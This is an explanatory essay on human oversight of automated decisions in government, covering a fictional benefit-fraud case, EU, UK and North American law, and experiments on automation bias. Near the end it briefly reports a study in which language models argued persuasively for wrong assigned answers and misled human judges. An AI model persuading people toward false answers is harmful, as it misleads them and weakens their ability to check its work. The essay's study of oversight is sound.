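# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI in security and government

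## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

In human-in-the-loop oversight, an automated system proposes an action and a person must approve it before it takes effect. Public bodies rely on it heavily. Police forces use software to match faces, welfare offices to pick out claims that look fraudulent, border agencies to rank travellers by risk, and armies to suggest targets. The usual answer to whether machines now make these decisions is that a human still takes the last step. Governments have written this requirement into their rules. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government.

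The phrase "human in the loop" comes from more than one field. In aviation, it means someone who keeps an automatic system from doing harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it means someone who authorises an attack, and in machine learning, it means someone whose corrections feed further training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how these meanings have become mixed, so an agency that promises a human in the loop has not yet promised anything definite. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the metaphor gives an impression of safety while hiding what the person does and what effect it has. They liken this use of the metaphor to greenwashing.

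### One fraud flag, from data to appeal

An invented example helps show where the humans are in the loop. Ana loses her warehouse job in May and claims unemployment benefit from June. In June, her old employer pays her the wages it owed for April. This imaginary benefit counts wages in the month the claimant earned them, so Ana has declared her income correctly and owes nothing.

The agency compares its claims with a file from the tax office, which lists payments by date of transfer and therefore shows wages in June. An official chose that file years ago because it was cheap to obtain. Someone else chose the past cases used to train the agency's statistical model to detect fraud, and included every case investigators had opened, whether or not they proved anything. The model gives Ana's record a score of 83 out of 100, which measures how closely her claim resembles those cases.

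A score leads to an alert only once someone sets a threshold, and the agency's fraud manager has set it at 80. Suppose this produces 2,000 alerts a month, a threshold of 90 would produce 400, and two reviewers each have 100 hours a month to check them. The reviewers can spend six minutes on each alert at the current threshold and would have thirty at the higher one. The manager meant only to decide how much fraud to look for, but the choice also limits how carefully reviewers can check each alert.

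Ana's alert goes to Jonas, a reviewer who may accept, change or reject what the system proposes. In this case, it proposes ending her benefit and demanding repayment. A designer has already decided whether his screen shows a red label and a number, or the payment itself with the employer's name. Jonas clicks "confirm" and a letter goes out. Ana has thirty days to appeal, a limit the legislature set. If she does, a second official looks at her payslip and can reverse the decision.

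Jonas's click is the decision point, the step at which a proposal becomes an act with consequences for someone. The software used before it is a decision-support system, which scores, ranks or recommends but leaves the act to a person. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In Ana's case these are the score, the alert, the click and the letter, and different people are responsible for each.

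The click is a small part of the human contribution. Crootof and colleagues point out that people also choose the training data and frame the question the system answers, and that lawmakers who look only at the person at the end overlook them. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where one draws it. In their example, an elevator has run without a human since the operators left if its task is to move to a requested floor, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, a human approves the decision at Ana's agency if the decision is the letter, but not if it is the selection of 2,000 people for suspicion, which nobody approves case by case.

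### In, on and out of the loop

Ana's agency keeps a human in the loop, since no letter goes out until a person clicks to approve it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The agency would have a human on the loop if letters went out two days after each alert unless an official at a dashboard held one back. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or watching at the time, though people set its limits beforehand.

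Michigan came close to the last arrangement with MIDAS, a system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them rarely checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they didn't reply. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of the system's fraud findings wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent were still wrong. The cases that reached a person may have differed from the start, since this was not an experiment. Still, a 44 percent error rate is not reassuring, yet after a class action the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination.

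The other standard examples are weapons. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) describes the French Crotale air-defence system, which detects and tracks targets automatically. Its operator is on the loop and has a short time to override the software's choice of sensor. The Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, can attack without human intervention. The distinction between these arrangements is not always clear. In 2012, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited.

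Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give reasons not to rank in, on and out of the loop from most human control to least. They define the positions by cause and effect. A human in the loop contributes something the process needs to reach a decision, while a human on the loop stands outside a process that runs by default and can prevent, modify or override its result. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies their distinction to approval and concludes that a person who must approve every output is a gate, and that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. An official on the loop who watches a dashboard closely and holds back one letter in fifty may well have more control than a reviewer in the loop who confirms all 2,000.

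A monitor can contribute to oversight without intervening. According to Baum and Laux, a monitor who looks at an output and deliberately leaves it alone certifies it, because the monitor would have stopped a bad one. The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change or reject, is therefore hard to interpret alone. A rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers have stopped reading the proposals.

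A reviewer can also read everything and still add nothing because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, despite other available evidence. Jonas would show this bias if he confirmed the alert because the score was high, even though Ana's April payslip was in the file. A colleague would show it by letting a plainly forged document pass because no alert had come up. The strength of the tendency has to be measured task by task. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for EU institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

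### What the reviewer is there to do

Even a reviewer free of automation bias needs to know what the job is, and rules that require a human seldom define it. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for the human and divide the first, correction, into three kinds. The list below applies these roles to Ana's case and adds some guesses about what each would require.

| Role | What Jonas would do | What he would need |
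|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Find out that the June payment was back pay | The payslip, and power to cancel the alert |
| Judge the individual case | See that a sound general rule fits Ana badly, say because she was in hospital when a deadline passed | Discretion under the rules |
| Correct bias | Notice that alerts fall unfairly on one group | A view of many cases at once |
| Provide resilience | Halt all letters when the tax file arrives corrupted | Authority to stop the system |
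| Give reasons | Explain the decision so that Ana can contest it | Insight into how the score arose |
| Respect dignity | Hear Ana as a person before deciding about her | Time, and contact with her |
| Carry responsibility | Answer for the decision afterwards | Power, information, judgment and time |
| Slow things down | Hold letters to a pace at which people notice trouble | Permission to be slow |
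| Stand in | Be the proof that the agency did something about the risks of automation | His presence |
| Keep a job for a person | Stay employed | His presence |
| Serve as interface | Enter Ana's answers and tell her the result | Plain language |

The word "oversight" covers roles with different requirements. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons for it must understand how it came about but, as Crootof and colleagues note, does not need the power to change it.

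A reviewer can do one job well and another badly on the same case. Suppose Jonas telephones Ana, listens to her, and sends a clear letter explaining that the tax file shows wages in June and how she can appeal. He has given reasons and treated her with respect, but he never asked for her payslip, which would have shown that the debt is false. A brusque colleague who never speaks to Ana, but opens the payslip and cancels the alert, gets the decision right and leaves her with no idea why she was under suspicion. A survey of claimants would favour Jonas, while an audit of the letters' accuracy would favour the colleague. An agency has to decide which job it wants done before it can say which of them is the better reviewer.

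The two jobs can even conflict. Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman found that people regard a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI is involved. Crootof and colleagues infer that a human could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the explanation is accurate. Jonas's courtesy might then make Ana less likely to appeal a mistake.

It is fair to hold Jonas responsible for the result if he has the power, information, judgment and time to decide. If he has only six minutes and a red label, he becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed, bought and deployed it. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend the human to play, but expect resistance because few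 designers will admit to putting someone there to take the blame.

### Tracking and tracing

The list of roles concerns the person at the decision point. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account that covers the whole chain. It starts from the demand for meaningful human control, which is made mostly about weapons and requires that people have enough understanding, time and power to determine what a system does. Many governments and scholars endorsed this demand before anyone had a detailed theory of it. The paper bases its theory on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are morally responsible for an action when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. If a machine is part of the mechanism through which people act, both requirements apply to the machine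 too.

The first becomes *tracking*. A system under meaningful human control must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the relevant facts, both in the actual case and in cases that might have arisen. The paper's example is an image classifier that was very successful at separating wolves from huskies but turned out to rely on the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The test is therefore whether the system would still classify an animal as a wolf if it were not one.

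In Ana's case, the relevant reason to stop a benefit is that the claimant hid income. The alert appeared even though the claimant had hidden none, because the model responds to the date of a transfer. One false alert does not disqualify the system, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that systems working with probabilities can qualify and that someone must set a reasonable standard of reliability. But a model that flags honest claimants whenever they receive back pay has the same fault as the classifier, and good average accuracy would not reveal it. A reviewer can correct this fault. The philosophers count human operators as part of the system, so if Jonas opens the payslip every time, the system as a whole responds to whether the claimant hid income.

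The second condition is *tracing*. The system's behaviour must trace back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. The analogy is with a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive later.

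The same person has to understand the system and take responsibility for the decision, but organisations easily divide these between people. In the paper's military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility, which creates a responsibility gap. In Ana's agency, the developer knows about the transfer dates but assumes that reviewers check them, while Jonas signs the letters and assumes that the tax office has already checked.

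Neither condition requires a person at the last step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can control a system from a distance in space and time, unlike writers such as Peter Asaro, who want a human decision close to each attack. They also insist that being present is not enough, since a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little.

The account does not settle whose reasons the system should track. The fraud manager wants to recover money cheaply, while the legislators wanted claimants to receive what they are due, so two people who both accept the tracking condition could disagree about whether Ana's agency meets it. Meeting both conditions also does not make a system good. On this view, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control and is fully guilty.

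### Having a reviewer and having review

Jonas's review is useful only if it would stop a wrong alert. To stop Ana's, he must be able to see the payslip, have time to open it, have the authority to cancel the alert, and expect no trouble for doing so. If any of these is missing, the letter goes out, however conscientious he is. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that a reviewer needs both the understanding to recognise that a case needs action and the control to take that action. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs and has the system changed. Jonas can stop Ana's letter, but only someone who reviews a month of alerts is likely to find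 the back-pay problem and replace the file.

Human review is only formal if it could not have changed the outcome. People often call this rubber-stamping. For example, from 2014 to 2019 an algorithm in Poland's public employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so an adviser in those offices could have to leave a category in place despite seeing that it was wrong.

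## What does the law require of officials who decide with AI?

An official who is allowed to override an algorithm but never dares to would satisfy some laws on human review and break others. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) sorts 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight into three groups. Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion. Ten of those fourteen concern American risk scores used in criminal justice and child protection, where developers, agencies and courts answered criticism by pointing out that staff can override the score. The remaining seven call for human input to be "meaningful".

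At Ana's agency, a ban on decisions by machine alone might require only Jonas's click. A rule about discretion would also require that he be free to refuse. Green finds three recurring conditions for meaningful input: the reviewer has the authority and competence to disagree, understands how the system works, and weighs all the relevant information without relying on the score. But none of the seven documents gives a standard for telling whether a particular arrangement meets these conditions. Green doubts that people can oversee these systems well under any of the three approaches, and would rather have public bodies decide whether an agency may adopt a system at all. Since the survey appeared, courts and lawmakers have supplied some of the missing definitions.

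### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping Ana's benefit clearly has such an effect. There are three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A welfare office would normally need the third exception.

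The rule restricts only decisions that are "solely" automated, so, as Green points out, any nominal human involvement takes a decision outside the letter of the rule. Most government algorithms in courts and child protection already left the final decision to a person, so the restriction did not address the cases that caused public anger. An agency with a fully automated system could avoid the rule by hiring someone to click to approve each decision.

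Europe's data protection authorities tried to close the gap by issuing guidance that oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". Under this guidance, Article 22 still applies to the agency if Jonas could not have changed the outcome. But the guidance does not bind courts, and it does not specify how much Jonas has to do.

A breach is easiest to prove when no person took part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the ride-hailing company Uber about €825 million, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber's system could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. The regulator examined the years 2018 to 2022 after 171 French drivers complained, and found that a human should have reviewed these decisions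 first. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, cites Article 22, which also binds public agencies, and the duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data. Uber said it would appeal.

If there was a reviewer, the evidence has to show what that person did. In 2019 the ICO, the British data protection regulator, took the view that a decision may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Routine agreement alone would be weak evidence, since a low override rate is ambiguous. If the agency's log showed that Jonas confirmed 1,000 alerts in a month, most within ten seconds, and never opened a payslip, his review would be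 much harder to defend than if it showed that he opened every file and still agreed.

Ana cannot see that log, but she has a right to information. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a February 2025 judgment that requires an organisation using automated decisions to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the organisation considers these a trade secret, it must put that claim to the competent authority or a court and cannot simply refuse to answer.

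### When the score is already the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has closed part of the gap by considering which step counts as the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

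In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that defence. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when the recipient "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise the woman would have struggled to get an explanation from either organisation, because SCHUFA knew how the score arose but denied deciding anything, and the bank that made the decision generally could not explain the score.

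Having a clerk at the bank therefore no longer protects the company that supplies the number. The same judgment held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains. It also held that where a statute authorises automated decisions, its safeguards must include at least the right to have a human intervene, to state one's view and to challenge the outcome.

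It is less certain how far this applies within a single agency. If an outside firm scored Ana and the agency stopped benefits in nearly every case above 80, the firm would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. But her agency runs its own model, and the CJEU based its reasoning on a situation with three parties, where the person scored might be owed an explanation by neither of the other two. Ana's lawyer would have to argue by analogy or fall back on claiming that Jonas's review was a token one.

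To use the SCHUFA rule, a claimant would need figures on what happened after each score. The most telling cases would be those where the recipient followed the score despite other evidence against it. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

### A person for every passenger match

Some laws require individual review outright, and the CJEU has said much more about what the reviewer must do under these laws. Under an EU directive on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold, national units screen air travellers for links to terrorism and serious crime. A computer first compares the records with databases or with criteria set in advance. If it finds a match, a person at the unit must check it before the unit may pass the traveller's data to the police or another authority.

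In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the traveller screening scheme but interpreted it as subject to strict conditions, partly because of its error rate. The European Commission's own assessment found that five in every six people flagged were false matches, as the digital rights network EDRi reports in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*. EDRi thinks this should have been enough to show that the screening is unsuitable, but the court relied on people to separate the false matches from the real ones.

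It required states to give these reviewers clear and objective criteria, and to give the unit the staff and resources it needs. The unit must document its reviews, and may not pass on a hit if the reviewer finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to think the result is discriminatory. If the reviewer's result differs from the computer's, the authority that receives the file must give preference to the reviewer's.

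The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned in part that if nobody can find out why a program produced a hit, the individual check may become pointless and the traveller may be unable to challenge the result. This limits which systems an agency may use, which goes further than telling reviewers to be careful.

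The unit's files are the first place to look for a breach. It would be a breach to send the police a hit with no record of a check, or to have no written review criteria. If a file records a check but contains no ground for suspicion beyond the hit itself, that would suggest the reviewer added nothing. The judgment interprets only this directive, so it does not give the same protection to everyone flagged by a government computer.

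### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act gives the most detailed list of what a reviewer must be able to do. Its oversight requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, migration, justice, employment and public benefits. A model that proposes ending a benefit and reclaiming money would count as high-risk.

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or markets it under their own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must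 give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples of evidence below apply these abilities to Ana's case.

| Clause of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot anomalies | The manual never mentions that the model relies on the date of a transfer |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Neither the screen nor the instructions warn against simply following the score |
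| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The screen presents 83 as an 83 percent chance of fraud |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The only working button is "confirm" |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Letters keep going out after someone notices that the tax file is corrupt |

A provider can comply with the clause on automation bias by helping Jonas stay aware that he might rely too much on the score, even if he still does. Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

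Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport. EU or national law may also waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are the areas where governments have most reason to use the technology.

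The Act requires the logs of these biometric systems to identify the people who verified a result. If an arrest was based on a match and the log names only one person, that would suggest a breach, unless a law had set aside the requirement for two people to verify the match. Two names entered a second apart should also raise doubts about whether they checked the match separately.

Article 26 covers the deployer, which in Ana's case is the agency. The agency must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also tell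 people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The data duty extends to the official who chose the tax file, whom a rule about Jonas's click would not cover. Workload records, training records and internal emails could prove a breach. An instruction not to cancel alerts, like those some Polish managers gave their advisers, would be strong evidence that the reviewers lacked authority.

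None of this binds Ana's agency yet. The high-risk duties for stand-alone uses such as welfare and policing were due in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the new dates generally come under the rules only after a substantial modification, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that buys a fraud model in 2026 may therefore have almost four years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it. Until then, a claimant in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

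### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

In the United Kingdom, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can issue regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that specify whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

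But the Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. The ICO describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Otherwise, an agency may automate significant decisions if it informs people, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request.

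Suppose Jonas's review is a rubber stamp. In the EU, on the regulators' reading of "solely", his agency would need a statute that authorises automated decisions. In Britain, it could lawfully stop Ana's benefit as long as it offered her the safeguards. A critic would therefore have to prove both that the human involvement was not meaningful and that a safeguard was missing. The change also relies more on people to complain. Green objects to such arrangements because many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and because the harm has already begun by the time anyone asks.

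The ICO's draft guidance from March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets a demanding standard for human review. A reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer also needs training in the system's logic and limits, and must take the relevant data into account. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count as review either, which excludes the control from a distance that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. The ICO gives the example of a human resources manager who meets the standard by reviewing clocking-in data before deciding to warn an employee about lateness.

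The draft guidance tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. If Jonas's agency has none, it will struggle to show that he did more than click, and a record dated after the letter went out would show that he was involved too late. The guidance is not final, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's own *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

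Police are subject to a variant of these rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended. A force may withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. Human review may therefore come after the decision has taken effect. The test for the intelligence services is looser still. The rules on automated decisions do not apply if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision, and on the wording, an opportunity that nobody uses could be enough.

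### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so it isn't limited to "solely" automated decisions. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to its likely effects. At the two lower levels, the system may decide without a person's direct involvement. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision, and the 2021 text that Green quotes also requires "specific human intervention points" during the process.

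This makes some breaches easy to find, such as a high-impact refusal with no official's decision in the file. Departments must also publish the assessment, so an outsider can check whether the department described the effects honestly. For example, a department might have avoided the duty to involve a human by wrongly rating a system that cuts off people's income as having little impact. An official's hurried decision would be harder to challenge, because the requirement for a human decision does not by itself require the official to take care.

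In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human is in the loop. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

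The memorandum leaves agencies to decide what oversight is suitable. An investigator could more easily show that an agency had no impact assessment, training records or appeal route, or that it used a non-compliant system without a waiver, than that its oversight was unsuitable. If an agency claimed that a score was not a principal basis for its decisions, an investigator could test that claim with data on how often officials departed from the score, much as in the SCHUFA case. A person like Ana generally cannot sue to enforce a memorandum, so the evidence would matter mostly to the budget office, inspectors and Congress.

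States have their own rules. Washington's 2020 face recognition law binds state and local agencies and requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that use the technology. California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. These rules bind businesses, not government offices, but they define human involvement more precisely than most laws for officials do. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all these conditions, the rules do not apply to that decision. A business that claimed this exemption but gave its reviewers only a score would be in breach if it had also failed to give people the notice and other rights that the rules require.

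## How often do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

A reviewer can have all the authority and training these laws require and still not notice that the system is wrong. It is hard to measure how often this happens in a real office, because if Jonas confirms a false alert and Ana never appeals, nobody records a mistake. In an experiment, researchers know which suggestions are wrong, often because they planted the errors, so they can count how many wrong suggestions people reject.

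The share of mistakes that people catch means little without the share of correct suggestions they reject, since a reviewer who cancelled every alert would catch every false one but also dismiss every real one. Many experiments report neither figure. Instead, they measure how often people agree with the system or change an answer after receiving its advice. These measures show whether the advice influenced people, but not whether they were right to follow it.

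### Cockpits and gauges

Much of the early research concerned aircraft. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. When the computer failed to report an event, these students responded only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. Students with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and the gauges, which were always right.

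Researchers call missing an event an error of omission and wrongly following a recommendation an error of commission. Jonas can make only errors of commission, because he never sees claims without an alert. A guard who watches camera feeds with the help of an automatic alarm can make both kinds.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of this research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that people monitor a machine poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. The review found this problem in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not solve it. It also found automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it.

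In the flight simulator, anyone who looked at the right gauge could see that the computer was wrong. Some officials have similar evidence, such as Ana's payslip. But when a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, nothing in the file can prove it wrong on the day of the decision.

### How many wrong suggestions people reject

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people in the United States a task that resembles office work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers, not an AI, had written the figures. They scored only the answers for the last seven tables,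 where four figures were wrong and three were right.

People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82 percent of slips such as a confused digit, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31 percent of errors that required applying the rules about which emissions count, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table the suggestion was right, but seeing this required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from electricity, and only 21 percent of participants accepted it.

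Ana's false alert is the type of error participants usually missed. If Jonas compares the alert with the tax file, everything will match, so he can find the mistake only by applying the benefit's rule about when wages count.

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The extra work led these participants to reject fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so they missed more errors but also spoiled fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the others. The requirement would still be a poor choice in an office where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

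A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and people whose first three suggestions were all wrong were hardly more suspicious of the next seven. Performance was more closely linked to attitudes towards AI. Participants who had expressed less favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate. But fewer than half of the participants had taken that survey, and the study could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. People spent about 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly, so a supervisor could not have used the time taken to tell who had noticed a mistake.

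In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came partly from real Florida records. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it denied parole to someone who later reoffended or granted it to someone who did not. Participants could not look up the answer, but in some cases they saw a simulated AI recommendation, which was right exactly half the time.

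Participants made the correct decision 60 percent of the time on their own and 59 percent of the time with the recommendations. They agreed with the recommendations 59 percent of the time. These figures imply that they accepted about 68 percent of the right recommendations and rejected only about half of the wrong ones. The recommendations contained no useful information, but they still made participants more likely to choose the recommended answer. Accuracy hardly changed because the recommendations helped about as often as they hurt.

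The paper's main claim is that a chart showing the AI's supposed bias made people fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, in either direction, was 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with recommendations and 11 with recommendations and the chart. However, participants decided 8 cases in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. An unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time would show an average gap of roughly 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers would not distort the results. But the gaps they found are about what chance alone would produce, so the experiment is weak evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

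### Questioning a language model

A reviewer can at least ask a language model for its reasons. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was wrong on exactly one of each participant's four.

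Participants reached the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model gave an argument for the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, the participant drew contradictory answers from the model or worked out the right answer by questioning it in several ways. Most of the rest were slips or lucky guesses. Skilful questioning therefore exposed the model's mistake in about one in five of the 192 cases.

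Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better when the model was wrong, but no better overall. In a second study, participants could check GPT-4's answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. So if Jonas had thirty minutes per alert instead of six, he might also become more certain of a false alert, depending on what he looked up.

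These models date from 2023 and are far weaker than those in use in late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a language model argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned to it, right or wrong. With stronger models, the judges agreed with the model more often and became less accurate. The models were told to persuade, so the result may not hold for ordinary mistakes, but it suggests that catch rates measured with GPT-3.5 may overstate how often people catch current models' mistakes.

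### Advice that fits what people already think

Automation bias makes people defer to a machine because it is a machine. People may also defer selectively, following advice when it fits their existing beliefs and questioning it when it doesn't. A reviewer who does this can override the system fairly often and still miss the errors that matter most.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both tendencies in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert in either the first study (605 participants) or the second (904 participants). In the second study, however, they were more likely to follow a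 prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether they believed the prediction came from an algorithm or a human.

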